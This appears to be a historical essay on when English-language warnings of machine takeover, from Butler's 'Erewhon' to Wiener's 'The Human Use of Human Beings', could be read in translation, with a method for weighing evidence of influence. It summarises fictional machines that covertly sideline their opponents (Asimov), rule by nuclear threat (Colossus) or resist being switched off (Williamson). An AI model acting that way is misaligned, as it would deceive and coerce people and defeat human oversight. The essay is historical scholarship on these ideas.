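# Which English-language warnings of machine takeover could be read in translation before 1970

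## What it means for a warning to be available

Between 1872 and 1969 several British and American authors warned that machines might come to control people. Samuel Butler, an English satirist, put the idea into his novel *Erewhon* in 1872. After the Second World War, once electronic computers were running, the mathematicians Norbert Wiener, in the United States, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good, in Britain, raised it again. In the 1950s and 1960s writers in Japan, the Soviet Union, Poland and Sweden published fiction and essays with similar ideas, which they may have taken from the English-language texts. Whether they did depends partly on a question that can be checked, which is whether each writer could have read the English text, in any form, by the time he or she wrote.

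In an invented example, a French novelist who reads no English publishes a story in 1960 about a computer that plans a city's electricity supply. The computer ends up governing the city because it draws up the duty rosters of the only engineers who could switch it off. An English essay of 1951 contains the same idea, including the rosters. Her story is an anticipation, a neutral word for a foreign text that states an idea also found in an English-language one, whether or not the author borrowed it. If she got the idea from the essay, through reading, a translation, a review or conversation, that is diffusion. If she got it any other way, it has an independent origin.

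A likeness between two texts cannot settle whether one influenced the other. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, complains that historians too often infer influence from resemblance alone, citing the dispute over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek argued in 1895 that the Declaration came essentially from the American bills of rights, and set passages from the two side by side to show it. Émile Boutmy, a French political scientist, answered in 1902 that the French Enlightenment, above all Rousseau, had at least as good a claim. Both men compared texts, and each could find the parallels he wanted. Later scholars treat the Declaration as a compromise among many sources.

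Historians of ideas have proposed a much stricter test, which requires that the later writer knew the earlier text, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have thought of it alone. Hardly any case would pass, and Hyrkkänen's *On Tracing Influences in Intellectual History* concludes that influence is practically impossible to prove. That may be right, but dates can still rule out some borrowings and make others more or less likely.

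### Three claims that sound alike

Mid-century writing about the new machines contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that machines can think, that they will displace workers, and that they may come to control people or escape human control. Only the third is a takeover warning. None of the claims implies the others. A thinking machine might obey every order, power looms put weavers out of work without controlling anyone, and a machine that does not think could still have power over people who have forgotten how to manage without it.

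French writing on cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has examples of all three claims. Johnson (2014) cites many of them in *‘French’ Cybernetics*. In 1950 the journal *Esprit* ran four articles under the heading "Machines à penser" (thinking machines). The science writer Pierre de Latil gave a chapter of his 1953 book to factories without people. In December 1948 the priest Dominique Dubarle wrote about the new science in *Le Monde*, under a title about a machine that would govern the world. Johnson describes Dubarle's article as mainly about machines replacing humans. The title therefore fits the third claim but Johnson's summary fits the second, so a historian would have to read the article itself to know what a reader of *Le Monde* could have learned from it.

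Some passages look like takeover warnings only when read out of context. In 1955 Albert Ducrocq, an electronics specialist, wrote that the machine meant to climb the chain of command and take possession of every post in it. He was describing factory automation, which he welcomed as a liberation because people would no longer have to serve as links in a control loop.

Translation makes this worse because "control" has no single French equivalent. The French *contrôle* usually means checking something after the event, so French writers, as Johnson shows, used several terms for the English word, including *commande*, *régulation* and *asservissement*. Engineers use *asservissement* for the coupling of a mechanism to its controller, but it is also the ordinary word for enslavement. A French sentence from 1955 that mentions machines and *asservissement* may therefore describe a control device,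 such as a thermostat, rather than enslavement.

### The dates of a text

A text is available to a writer when it is in print, in a language the writer can read, and in a place where he or she can get it. The first date when all three conditions hold is the writer's earliest possible date for that text. Work the writer finished before then cannot derive from the text in that form.

"In that form" matters because one text can have five dates. On the date of composition, at most the author's friends could see it. If it was a lecture or broadcast, it also has a date of delivery, when only the audience could hear it. The date of first print can be years later. One of Turing's 1951 talks was not printed until 1959, when his mother published it. The last two are the date of a translation and the date of a translation of a revised edition. Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, with a second edition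 in 1961. A translation of the first edition can't contain what he added for the second, but a translation printed after 1961 could follow either, so the historian has to find out which text the translator used.

The foreign work must also be dated carefully. If the French novelist finished her story in 1957 but published it in 1960, the year to compare is 1957. Using the publication year would add three years in which she could have read the essay, making borrowing seem more likely.

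### Ways round a missing translation

*Cybernetics* had no French translation until 2014, yet Johnson calls its effect in France almost immediate. Readers with some English could get the original in France because the Paris firm Hermann was one of its first publishers. Everyone else could learn about it through intermediaries. After Dubarle's article, essays appeared in *Critique*, *Les Temps modernes*, *La Pensée* and the *Nouvelle Revue française*, all by the summer of 1953. Paris also had conferences on cybernetics in 1950 and 1951, and a study circle that met fourteen times between 1951 and 1953. Popular books by Latil, Ducrocq and the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud followed. Ducrocq's work was translated into German, so a German reader could have had Wiener's ideas at third hand, by way of Paris.

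Scientists could also get translations that ordinary book lists miss. *Translation-spotting* (Elsherif and Rozmysłowicz, 2025) describes how in 1940 the CNRS, the French national research centre, began publishing a journal of French abstracts of articles from around the world and opened a service from which scientists could order translations of foreign papers. Many such translations never went on sale. The CNRS listed them, at first for internal use and from 1952 in a monthly catalogue, and by January 1961 it was collecting reports from 153 French institutions. Britain had an *Index of Unpublished Translations* from 1951. Elsherif and Rozmysłowicz searched in six languages, including Polish but not Russian or Japanese, and found such lists only in English, French and German. Their survey therefore doesn't show what a Soviet or Japanese author might have had on file at an institute.

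Conversation can spread ideas before they are printed, but it leaves the least evidence. Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* because Enrique Freymann, the director of Hermann, heard him describe his work over lunch in Paris in 1947 and asked for a book. So at least one person in France knew the outline of Wiener's work a year before the book came out.

Some of these channels convey less of a warning than others. An abstract has room for little more than a thesis, and a reviewer taken with the thinking machine may leave out the warning. Some journals append a short summary in a second language, which can give readers the claim without the argument. A physicist could get hold of an in-house translation at a research centre, but a novelist probably could not. The lack of a published translation therefore makes influence less likely, because the other channels convey less, but does not rule it out. For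 each channel, the historian has to ask whether the warning itself got through, and to whom.

### Dating a translation, and arguing that there was none

Dating a known translation is the easier job. The best evidence is the imprint, meaning the publisher, place and year printed in the book, and a national library that received a copy will usually confirm it. Imprints can be false, however. In *Finding Translations*, Poupaud, Pym and Torres Simón (2009) note that printers of many older translations into French put "Amsterdam" or "Brussels" on the title page to escape the censor. This also spared them from depositing a copy with the state, so the books are missing from the national library and from every list based on its holdings.

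To argue that no translation existed, historians usually turn first to the *Index Translationum*, a list of translated books. The League of Nations began it in 1932, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, has run it since 1948, according to Zehnalová (2023), in *Digital Data for the Sociology of Translation and the History of Translation*. The online version starts in 1979, and DataHub's *Index Translationum* page explains that earlier entries are only in the printed volumes. An online search will therefore miss a translation that was published in 1952 and never reprinted, so an empty result is not evidence that no such translation existed. The catalogue of the German literature archive, DLA Marbach, shows that the printed volumes stop after 1940 and resume with one for 1948. Each volume also contains late entries for earlier years, so a search for a book from 1952 needs to include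 the next few volumes.

Even a complete search of the *Index* has limits. The newsletter Translation Patterns notes that national agencies supplied the entries with delays and gaps. Each country also decided what counted as a book. Poupaud and colleagues recommend the *Index* for rough, large-scale comparisons averaged over several years, which is nearly the opposite of checking whether one particular book existed in one particular language.

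National library catalogues are often fuller than the *Index*, though not always. Zehnalová compared the online *Index* with the catalogue of the Czech National Library, counting translations of Czech authors into English, French, German and Russian. The *Index* had 245 for Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and the library had 383. For the comic novelist Jaroslav Hašek, the counts were 129 and 266. Part of the gap arises because the online *Index* starts late, while the library count has no time limit and both men died before the Second World War. For Milan Kundera the *Index* had more, 263 to 159, so neither list can replace the other. The Czech library has no legal duty to catalogue what foreign publishers bring out.

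Catalogues are also awkward to search. Zehnalová found that many do not let users search by translator or combine a source language with a target language, so it helps to know the title already. But titles can change in translation, as when Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* became *Cybernétique et société*.

These tools all cover books but not journal articles, and a catalogue entry for an anthology may give the editor and title without naming the stories inside. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence that a book was not translated, but very little evidence about an article. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful search would find 95 of every 100 translated books but only 20 of every 100 translated articles, and that the historian starts by assuming that a translation is as likely as not. An empty search would then lower the chance that a translation exists to about 5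 per cent for a book, but only to 44 per cent for an article.

### Putting the evidence together

The reasoning is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean that borrowing and independent origin are equally likely. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = (chance of this evidence if the writer borrowed) ÷ (chance of this evidence if she did not)

This example uses invented numbers. The odds that the French novelist borrowed from an English text start out even. Among writers who borrowed, 80 per cent had a translation, and the rest used a review or some other channel. Among writers who did not borrow, 40 per cent also had a translation within reach. Learning that a translation was available therefore doubles the odds that the novelist borrowed (80/40), and learning that none was available cuts them to a third of what they were (20/60).

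In both stories, the machine turns on the people who built it. This plot is so common that perhaps 90 per cent of borrowers would include it, against 75 per cent of writers working alone, which gives a factor of only 1.2 in favour of borrowing. The duty rosters are stronger evidence. Perhaps 20 per cent of borrowers would copy such a small detail, but only about 1 in 100 writers who had never come across the essay would think of it, which gives a factor of 20.

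| Evidence | Odds of borrowing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Translation existed | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| No translation | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Translation, shared commonplace | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| No translation, shared commonplace | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Translation, shared rosters | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| No translation, shared rosters | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |

Most of the evidence for borrowing comes from the rosters. With them, borrowing is more likely than not even if no translation existed, and the sensible next step is to look for the review or the friend who passed the essay on. Without them, a translation and a commonplace together raise the probability of borrowing to only 71 per cent, which is a weak finding.

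The result depends heavily on the 1 in 100, which is the figure a historian is most likely to get wrong. If a popular play of the 1930s had already used the rosters, both authors could have taken them from there. The chance of the detail appearing without borrowing might then be 1 in 10, and the factor would drop from 20 to 2. Searching widely also weakens the evidence, because someone who checks a hundred unconnected foreign stories for the rosters should expect about one match by luck. The factors for several shared details can't always be multiplied together. Three details from the same paragraph of the essay are not much better evidence than one, because a writer with that paragraph in front of her could easily have taken all three.

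A date outweighs every shared detail only when it rules out borrowing. If the novelist finished her story before she could have read the essay, the factor for borrowing from the essay in that form is zero, and multiplying it by 20 still gives zero. An older source, an earlier form of the essay such as a talk or a manuscript, or coincidence would then have to explain the shared rosters.

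## Samuel Butler's Erewhon and later fiction in translation

Butler's warning had longer to spread than any of the others. By 1960 *Erewhon* had been in print for 88 years and was available in French, German and Japanese. It is therefore easy to suggest Butler as a source for any later story in which machines rule, but much harder to show that he was, because by then many other authors had used the same plot, and some of the best known did not write in English.

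### The argument of "The Book of the Machines"

Butler first published the idea at 27, while farming sheep in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter under the heading *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier. Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that has developed far faster than any animal, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the world's largest steamship. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thinks this power will in time serve machines as intellect has served humans.

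He expects the machines to keep us as we keep horses and dogs, and to treat us well because they will need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. He thinks people will probably be better off. Then he abruptly calls for "war to the death" against every machine. To anyone who objects that society could not manage without them, he replies that this proves the servitude has already begun. The reply is unfair, since it turns any reluctance to give up ploughs and pumps into evidence of slavery. But it contains a serious point, that a society may notice its dependence only after it has lost the means to end it.

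Butler says in his prefaces to *Erewhon* that he enlarged the letter for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, which printed it as "The Mechanical Creation" on 1 July 1865, and then rewrote it for the novel. *Erewhon* appeared at the end of March 1872. In it, a traveller named Higgs crosses a mountain range and finds a country with almost no machinery, where his watch horrifies the inhabitants. He learns that some four hundred years earlier a professor convinced the Erewhonians with a treatise arguing that machines would supplant mankind. They destroyed every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reached by haggling, and banned all further invention. Higgs's translations of long extracts from the treatise make up the chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

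The professor's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The earth was once a hot ball with no life on it. An observer at that time would have thought it impossible for consciousness to arise there, yet it did. The fact that machines have little or no consciousness now is therefore no guarantee that they never will.
2. Machines are changing much faster than living things. If conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, machines have made their great advances in the last thousand, and the world may have another twenty million years to run.
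3. People already serve machines. Many spend their whole lives tending them, and if every tool and all knowledge of mechanics vanished at once, mankind would die out within weeks.
4. Nobody can opt out. Machines cannot compete with one another unaided, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to adopt the better machine falls behind those who do.
5. It is no answer that machines cannot reproduce without human help. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.
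6. There will be no battle. The change will come so gradually that people will never feel a sudden loss, and their wishes will never clash with the machines' sharply enough to start a fight.
7. People should therefore stop all progress now and destroy the most advanced machines, even though those machines are harmless in themselves. What the professor fears is the speed at which they are turning into something else.

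The argument is weakest between the third step and the conclusion, because depending on something does not mean being ruled by it. A shepherd would starve without his flock but still controls it, and Butler himself points out in his letter that people depend on animals as machines depend on people. The fourth step supports the conclusion better. If competition punishes everyone who rejects a better machine, people may go on choosing each improvement and still have no real choice about the overall direction. This step does not require machines to be conscious, although the professor spends a good deal of time trying to show that they could be.

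Butler also includes a reply from a second Erewhonian writer, who argues that machines are only limbs kept outside the body, so that a man with a spade has in effect lengthened his forearm. On this view, better machines make better people, and destroying them would be self-mutilation. Butler had published an article along these lines in New Zealand, and he records that it led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*. He evidently took this view at least as seriously as the warning.

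Butler may not have meant his warning, the earliest of these, seriously. *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (Atmore, 2014) calls the novel an exercise in irony and leaves open how seriously Butler wanted readers to take it. Reviewers in 1872 thought he was making fun of Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and said he had the deepest admiration for Darwin. He described the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that they fitted another book, which he would not name. The novel still counts as a takeover warning, because a reader in Paris or Tokyo could take the idea from it without seeing the irony. According to St John's College, Cambridge, on its page *Erewhon (1872)*, readers at first found the notion of conscious machines amusing, and serious debate came later. Turing cited Butler in both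 1950 and 1951.

### When Erewhon could be read in other languages

The first edition of Erewhon already contained the machine chapters. Butler revised the novel in 1901 and added about sixty pages, mainly, as he admits, to renew the copyright. A translation of either version would therefore include the warning unless the translator cut those chapters.

The French translation of *Erewhon* is the best documented. Valery Larbaud, a novelist who did much to make English-language writers known in France, translated the book, including the machine chapters, for the publishing house of the *Nouvelle Revue française* in 1920. A French writer who knew no English could therefore have read Butler's whole argument almost thirty years before Wiener published *Cybernetics*.

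The Phaidon press in Vienna published Butler's *Erewhon* in German as *Jenseits der Berge* (1928), or "beyond the mountains". The subtitle places the story in "Aipotu", which is "Utopia" backwards. A bookseller's description quotes a note at the back of the volume, which names Herberth E. Herlitschka as the authorised translator and the eighteenth, revised edition as his source. At 335 pages, the book is long enough to be the complete novel, including the machine chapters, but a list of chapters would be better evidence.

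There are also reports of a Dutch version from 1873 and a German one from 1879. The German title is given as *Ergindwon*, an anagram of *nirgendwo* ("nowhere"), just as *Erewhon* is an anagram of the English word. If the German report is right, the earliest possible date for a German reader moves from 1928 to 1879. The obvious places to check are the biography by Butler's friend Henry Festing Jones, *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon* (1919), and the catalogue of Butler's books and papers by Jones and Bartholomew, *The Samuel Butler Collection at Saint John's College, Cambridge* (1921). Until someone has confirmed that the two versions exist and checked their contents, the safe dates are 1920 for French and 1928 for German.

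The library record of the Japanese translation may not show when it first appeared. Japan's National Diet Library holds Butler's *エレホン* (1952), translated by Yamamoto for the paperback series Iwanami Bunko. The series dates from 1927 and often reprints its older titles, so the 1952 volume might be a new printing of a pre-war translation. There are reports of a pre-war version, but they could stem from confusion with an edition that the Tokyo publisher Kenkyusha issued in 1924 in its series of English classics. Open Library's entry for that *Erewhon* (1924) describes an English text with an introduction and notes in Japanese. A student with a few years of English could have worked through it with the help of the notes, but someone who read only Japanese could not.

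The library's contents list for the 1952 translation breaks off at chapter four, so we cannot confirm from it that the machine chapters are there. The first chapters take about seven pages each, and at that rate the revised novel's 29 chapters would need a little over 200 pages. Later chapters are longer, but this volume has 301 pages, which was probably enough for all of them. A Japanese reader could therefore have read the argument by 1952 at the latest, six years before Abe Kōbō began to serialise his own novel about a computer. A search that found only the library's other translation, Ishihara's *エレホン* (1979), would put the date 27 years too late and wrongly rule out any influence.

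The argument also appeared in magazine essays. In November 1929 the Chilean novelist Manuel Rojas published *Las máquinas en Erewhon* in *Atenea*, the monthly review of the University of Concepción. He began by retelling how the Erewhonians captured Higgs and took him before a judge. The essay is about the novel's treatment of machines, but a search for Spanish translations of the novel would miss it. Russian is the large gap, since *Erewhon* seems to have had no Russian translation before 1970. A Soviet writer would have had to read it in English or another foreign language, or rely on someone else's summary.

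### Later stories in which machines rule

American and British authors returned to the plot of machine takeover after 1945, replacing steam engines with robots and computers. They imagined quite different ways for the machines to rule.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in July 1947, is about robots built to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow that order so literally that they take over all dangerous work, then all tools, sports and hobbies that might cause an injury, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. People are left to sit with folded hands, as the title describes. Nobody can switch the robots off, because their inventor protected the machine that directs them from all interference, including his own. Williamson continued the theme in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949).

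Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" came out in the same magazine in June 1950 and became the last story in his collection *I, Robot* later that year. Four great computers called the Machines plan the world economy. A politician notices small errors in production and suspects sabotage. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately to move their opponents quietly out of influential jobs, while doing each of them as little harm as possible. She concludes that mankind no longer has any say in its future, and she is pleased, because she thinks the Machines know better than people do what is good for them. Williamson's story has much the same outcome but presents it as a bad one.

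In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), a computer called EPICAC decides what the United States will produce, and machine-scored tests determine who may have a career. Engineers and managers run the factories, and most other people do make-work or serve in the army. Rebels smash the machines, but before long they are happily repairing a drinks dispenser. Much of the novel is about lost jobs, but the planning computer brings it closer to a takeover warning, as does the ending, which shows the kind of dependence on machines that Butler's professor described.

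D. F. Jones, a former British naval officer, imagined a takeover by force in *Colossus* (1966). The American government hands control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it and fires missiles when the two governments try to break the connection. From then on it rules by threat and promises that mankind will come to be grateful.

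Bibliographies of science fiction usually give these dates for the first book translations. A dash means only that no date is established.

| English-language book | French | German | Italian | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Humanoids* (1949) | 1950 | 1952 | – | – | – |
| *I, Robot* (1950) | 1967 | 1952 | 1963 | 1964 | 1963 |
| *Player Piano* (1952) | 1975 | 1964 | – | 1967 | 1975 |

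*Colossus* is not in the table because its translations can matter only for works finished after 1966. Translations of "With Folded Hands" are hard to date because magazine stories usually reach other languages in anthologies.

German readers had the best access to these warnings. In 1952 the Düsseldorf publisher Karl Rauch brought out both Williamson's novel, in which robots protect people until they are helpless, and Asimov's *I, Robot*, with its benevolent planners. Both appeared in a short series with commentaries by Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher living in the United States who later wrote about the consciousness of machines. French readers could read Williamson's novel in 1950 but *I, Robot* only in 1967.

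Anatoly Dneprov was publishing fiction about machines in the Soviet Union from 1958, six years before the Moscow edition of Asimov's *I, Robot*, and Abe finished his serial in 1959, four years before the Japanese edition. Neither writer can have drawn on these translations for those works, though the dates don't rule out his having read the American magazine. Anyone using the Moscow edition as evidence for later Soviet writing would also need to check that it includes "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the book, because Soviet collections of foreign stories often left some out.

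Some of these books are hard to find in catalogues because their titles changed in translation. Williamson's novel became *Wing 4* in German, after the robots' home planet. Vonnegut's became *Das höllische System* ("The Infernal System") in German. The Russian translation was called *Utopia 14*, the title of a 1954 American paperback edition.

### What a shared plot can prove

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, shows artificial workers turning on their makers, so readers in Moscow, Paris or Tokyo did not need an English-language author to imagine such a revolt. In the play, a factory mass-produces workers called robots from a synthetic living substance rather than metal. The robots do all the world's work and fight its wars, then rise up and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The word "robot" entered English from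 this play.

Čapek's play also reached other languages faster than any of the English-language texts. A German translation appeared in 1922, and the play opened in New York the same year. A Japanese translation followed in 1923, and Paris staged the play in 1924. In Russia, the novelist Alexei Tolstoy wrote his own version, *The Revolt of the Machines*, in 1924. Readers or theatregoers in all these languages could therefore encounter a story of machine rebellion before Williamson had published anything. The French novelist Romain Rolland also published a film scenario called *La Révolte des machines* in 1921, and Čapek compared his robots to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend in Prague.

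This is why the shared plot is such weak evidence. Suppose, in another invented case, that a foreign author of 1960 certainly took the rule of the machines from one of five earlier texts within reach. With nothing else to go on, each text has a one in five chance of being the source. If the story also shares a detail with only one of the five, and that detail is as telling as the duty rosters (a factor of 20), the odds in favour of that text rise from 1:4 to 5:1.

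Butler offers several details of that kind. A law that destroys every machine younger than a fixed age would be a strong sign of *Erewhon*, and so would the clover and the bumblebee. The absence of any revolt is a weaker sign. Butler's machines never rise, because people give way to them one improvement at a time, while Čapek's robots seize power with weapons. A foreign story about an armed rising is therefore closer to *R.U.R.*, whatever else its author had read. Planned errors that push opponents out of their jobs would suggest Asimov. A computer that merely runs the economy is too general to point to him, since anyone who had heard of economic planning and computers could combine them.

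Authors sometimes name their sources. Tolstoy stated in print that he had taken his theme from Čapek, and that Čapek's theme had come from English and French. Few cases of diffusion are so well documented, but Tolstoy's statement did not end the argument. The Russian translator of *R.U.R.* sued him for plagiarism and lost.

Reviewers connected *Erewhon* with Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel about an advanced people living underground, and many credited Butler's success to it. Butler replied that he had finished all but the last twenty pages and a few sentences of his book before he saw the first advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and that he had left his manuscript with a publisher on 1 May 1871. He said he avoided reading the other novel until he had returned his final proofs, and was then surprised by the number of small resemblances. Most of this rests on his word,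 but his machine argument certainly predates Bulwer-Lytton's novel, because its first version was printed in 1863.

It is harder to say whether Butler influenced *R.U.R.* itself. Čapek had studied in Berlin and Paris and read German and French. Larbaud's translation came out in the same year as the play, so Čapek had at most a few months to read and use it, and perhaps no time at all. The Vienna translation came out eight years after the play. But if the German version of 1879 exists and includes the machine chapters, Čapek could have read Butler's argument at any time in his adult life.

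## Wiener's The Human Use of Human Beings

After the war the takeover warning moved from novels into non-fiction. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained cybernetics and his fears about it to general readers, without the mathematics of his earlier book, *Cybernetics*. The Boston publisher, Houghton Mifflin, claimed on the front cover that "mechanical brains" could destroy human values or help people to realise them as never before, according to a bookseller's listing, Lopez Books' *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In a new 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned of in both books had by then clearly emerged.

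Most of what Wiener says about control by machines comes in the last twelve pages of one chapter, "Some Communication Machines and Their Future". The chapter begins with devices that do obvious good, such as a glove that would let deaf people feel speech through their fingers. He then turns to machines with "some very sinister possibilities", starting with one that plays chess.

### A chess machine that stops playing chess

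Wiener had proposed a chess computer that would look two moves ahead, score every position it could reach and choose the best. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested a better version that would look further whenever a piece was under threat. Wiener accepted that Shannon's version might play like a strong amateur, or even a master. Neither machine would learn from its games, but he thought a machine that did was probably not far off.

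Wiener distinguishes a learning machine's constraints, which the designer fixes permanently, from its preferences, which are tendencies that experience can change. If the rules of chess are constraints, the machine may learn new tactics but will always play chess. Otherwise, Wiener says, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something completely different.

This is the clearest passage in the book about a machine escaping its makers' purpose, and it involves no wicked owner. It is incomplete as a takeover warning, because a chess program that stops playing chess has no power over anyone. But Shannon had suggested that the chess machine might be a first step towards one that judges military situations and picks the best move, which would have some power. Wiener told his readers to take this seriously because Washington was already interested in game theory, the mathematics of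 choosing well when the outcome also depends on other people's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set it out in a book that Wiener calls great.

### Dubarle's governing machine

To show where such machines might lead, Wiener translated a long passage from Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that campaigns against new technology, reprinted the full French text in *Règne machinal* (2021). Johnson's summary fits only part of the article. Dubarle first discusses what computers can do and how they resemble the nervous system, but the last part is about government. The heading is "Towards the governing machine", without the words "the world" that Johnson gives.

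Dubarle starts from the fact that the new machines all collect information, work on it until they reach a solution and, if necessary, carry the solution out. Some already existed in 1948, such as the predictors that aimed anti-aircraft guns at the place where a plane would probably be. Others were only ideas, such as a machine to run a postal cheque office.

Dubarle then asks whether a state could have such a machine. It would gather figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology and work out what was most likely to happen next. Nobody can predict people exactly, but the gun predictors showed that a machine could work with probabilities, and the idea of a chess machine suggested that it could also choose the best decision. Dubarle treats government as a game in von Neumann's sense, with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed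 player in every field and the sole coordinator of everyone's decisions. The state could then win the game without violence, because all the other players would have to choose between rapid ruin and cooperation with its plan.

The state in Dubarle's argument wins because it is both the best-informed player and the only coordinator, which leaves its opponents no way to combine. Better information alone would not be enough, since a player who knows more than anyone else can still lose to a coalition, and coalitions are a large part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Dubarle assumes the state's monopoly on coordination and does not show how a machine would create it, so his argument works best for a state that already plans most of the economy.

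Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because people react to the results of each move and so change the rules of the game. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He saw only two ways to make prediction stable. Most people could remain unaware of what was happening while skilled players took advantage of them, or they could agree to leave the decisions to a few leaders. He feared a world state in which making the masses happy on average required deliberate injustice.

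Wiener thought the review very penetrating. But he told readers not to worry that the machine would take control by itself, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of the independent purpose of a human being. The passage is almost entirely about the owners of machines. Wiener feared that one person or group would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would adopt political methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War already had a kind of governing machine, made up of officials who applied game theory mechanically.

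According to Wiener, people have so far been saved from domination because a machine cannot yet allow for the great variety of human behaviour. It could rule only a society whose members had become practically identical. This is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because if rulers can govern by machine only when people are predictable, they have a reason to make them more predictable. Dubarle had already described how they might do it, in lines that Wiener had just quoted.

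Wiener added that he was underlining Butler's warning. His one-sentence summary of *Erewhon* was that machines unable to act for themselves conquer mankind by using people as their organs. He also advised readers not to take Butler too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time understood how automata behave. Any translator who kept this paragraph passed on a short version of Butler's idea. This matters most for Russian readers, who apparently had no Russian translation of *Erewhon*.

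Dubarle's text changed slightly in Wiener's English version. Dubarle imagined the machine making up for the failings of politicians and their institutions, using the word *têtes* ("heads"), but in Wiener's version it makes up for the failings of "the brain". Dubarle's machine takes account of the measures that can be taken at a given moment, which most naturally means policies. In Wiener's version these become quantities that can be measured. Dubarle also joked about people who long for *le meilleur des mondes*, the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but the allusion is lost in Wiener's "the best of worlds". The differences are small, but a later author who repeated one of them would probably have got the governing machine from Wiener's book rather than the newspaper.

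### The monkey's paw and the genie

Wiener also worried about people letting a machine decide for them, even when nobody is trying to control anyone. He contrasts "know-how" (skill in achieving a purpose) with "know-what" (knowing what one's purposes should be). His example is a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music. Wiener expected Americans to treat machine-made decisions the same way, admiring the machine's skill without asking about the principles behind its decisions.

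He illustrates the result with two stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a father uses a magic paw to wish for money. His son's employer then sends him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at work. In the other story, from the *One Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and lets out an angry genie.

Wiener compares the monkey's paw to a decision-making machine that cannot learn. Such a machine is "completely literal-minded" and carries out its instructions even when they don't match what its owner wanted, which is the literal-wish problem. He compares the genie to a machine that can learn, which is not obliged to make the decisions its owners would have made, or even decisions they would accept.

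A city might tell a computer to shorten the waiting list for public housing. A literal machine might strike off everyone who fails to answer a letter within a day, which shortens the list without housing anybody. A learning machine might start with sensible rules, learn over the years that some districts complain less than others, and shift all the delays to them. Officials could have caught the literal machine's mistake by reading its rules in advance, but this would not have revealed the learning machine's mistake, which developed only after it was in use.

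Wiener's advice suits the literal machine better than the learning machine. "Woe to us", he writes, if we let a machine decide our conduct before we have examined the laws of its action and made sure we can accept its principles. With a learning machine, this examination would cover only the constraints, and he does not explain how to check the rest. He returned to learning machines in his later work.

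These two comparisons concern machines much more than the passage on Dubarle does. The father in Jacobs's story has no wish to control anyone, and the harm comes from the way the paw works and from his own carelessness. Even so, Wiener blames people for handing over their responsibility. He then extends the danger beyond computers by using the word "machine" to cover government offices, laboratories, armies and corporations that use human beings as "cogs and levers and rods", and says that a monkey's paw of skin and bone is just as deadly as one of steel.

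Wiener also made a mistake that could help trace his influence. He has the father wish for a hundred pounds, but in Jacobs's story he wishes for two hundred. Stories about wishes that go wrong exist in many languages, and Jacobs's was well known, so a foreign author could mention the paw without having read Wiener. But if the author gives the sum as a hundred pounds, he or she very probably had read Wiener, or someone who had.

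### What changed between 1950 and 1954

Wiener revised the book for a second edition in 1954. Mark Stahlman, posting to a mailing list as Newmedia (2006), calls the two versions practically different books in *cybernetics and the Internet*. In his introduction to the 1989 reprint, the historian Steve Heims also finds them significantly different, but adds that several chapters are essentially unchanged.

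The book's purpose changed most between the 1950 and 1954 editions. In 1950 Wiener said that he wanted to explain what machines could do and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of them. He called the book a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. In 1954 he built it around the American physicist Willard Gibbs and the role of chance in modern science. The 1954 edition also dropped much of his final attack on American politics, in which he had accused generals and businessmen of admiring Soviet propaganda methods and described the FBI as a political censor. Heims connects the milder tone with the anti-Communist campaigns of those years, when a publisher might well have preferred a different subject.

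The warnings about machines seem to have changed much less. In the closing pages of the 1950 edition, Wiener complains that the worship of know-how over know-what is "again" holding Americans back, so he must have drawn the contrast earlier in the book. In the 1954 edition, this contrast leads straight into the fairy tales. Wiener also labelled some of his additions to the chapter. He begins a passage on the light-seeking machines of Grey Walter, a British brain researcher, by saying that such devices are new since the first edition. He doesn't introduce the governing machine or the wishes this way, although the discussion of game theory includes a reference to the 1950s that he must have added later.

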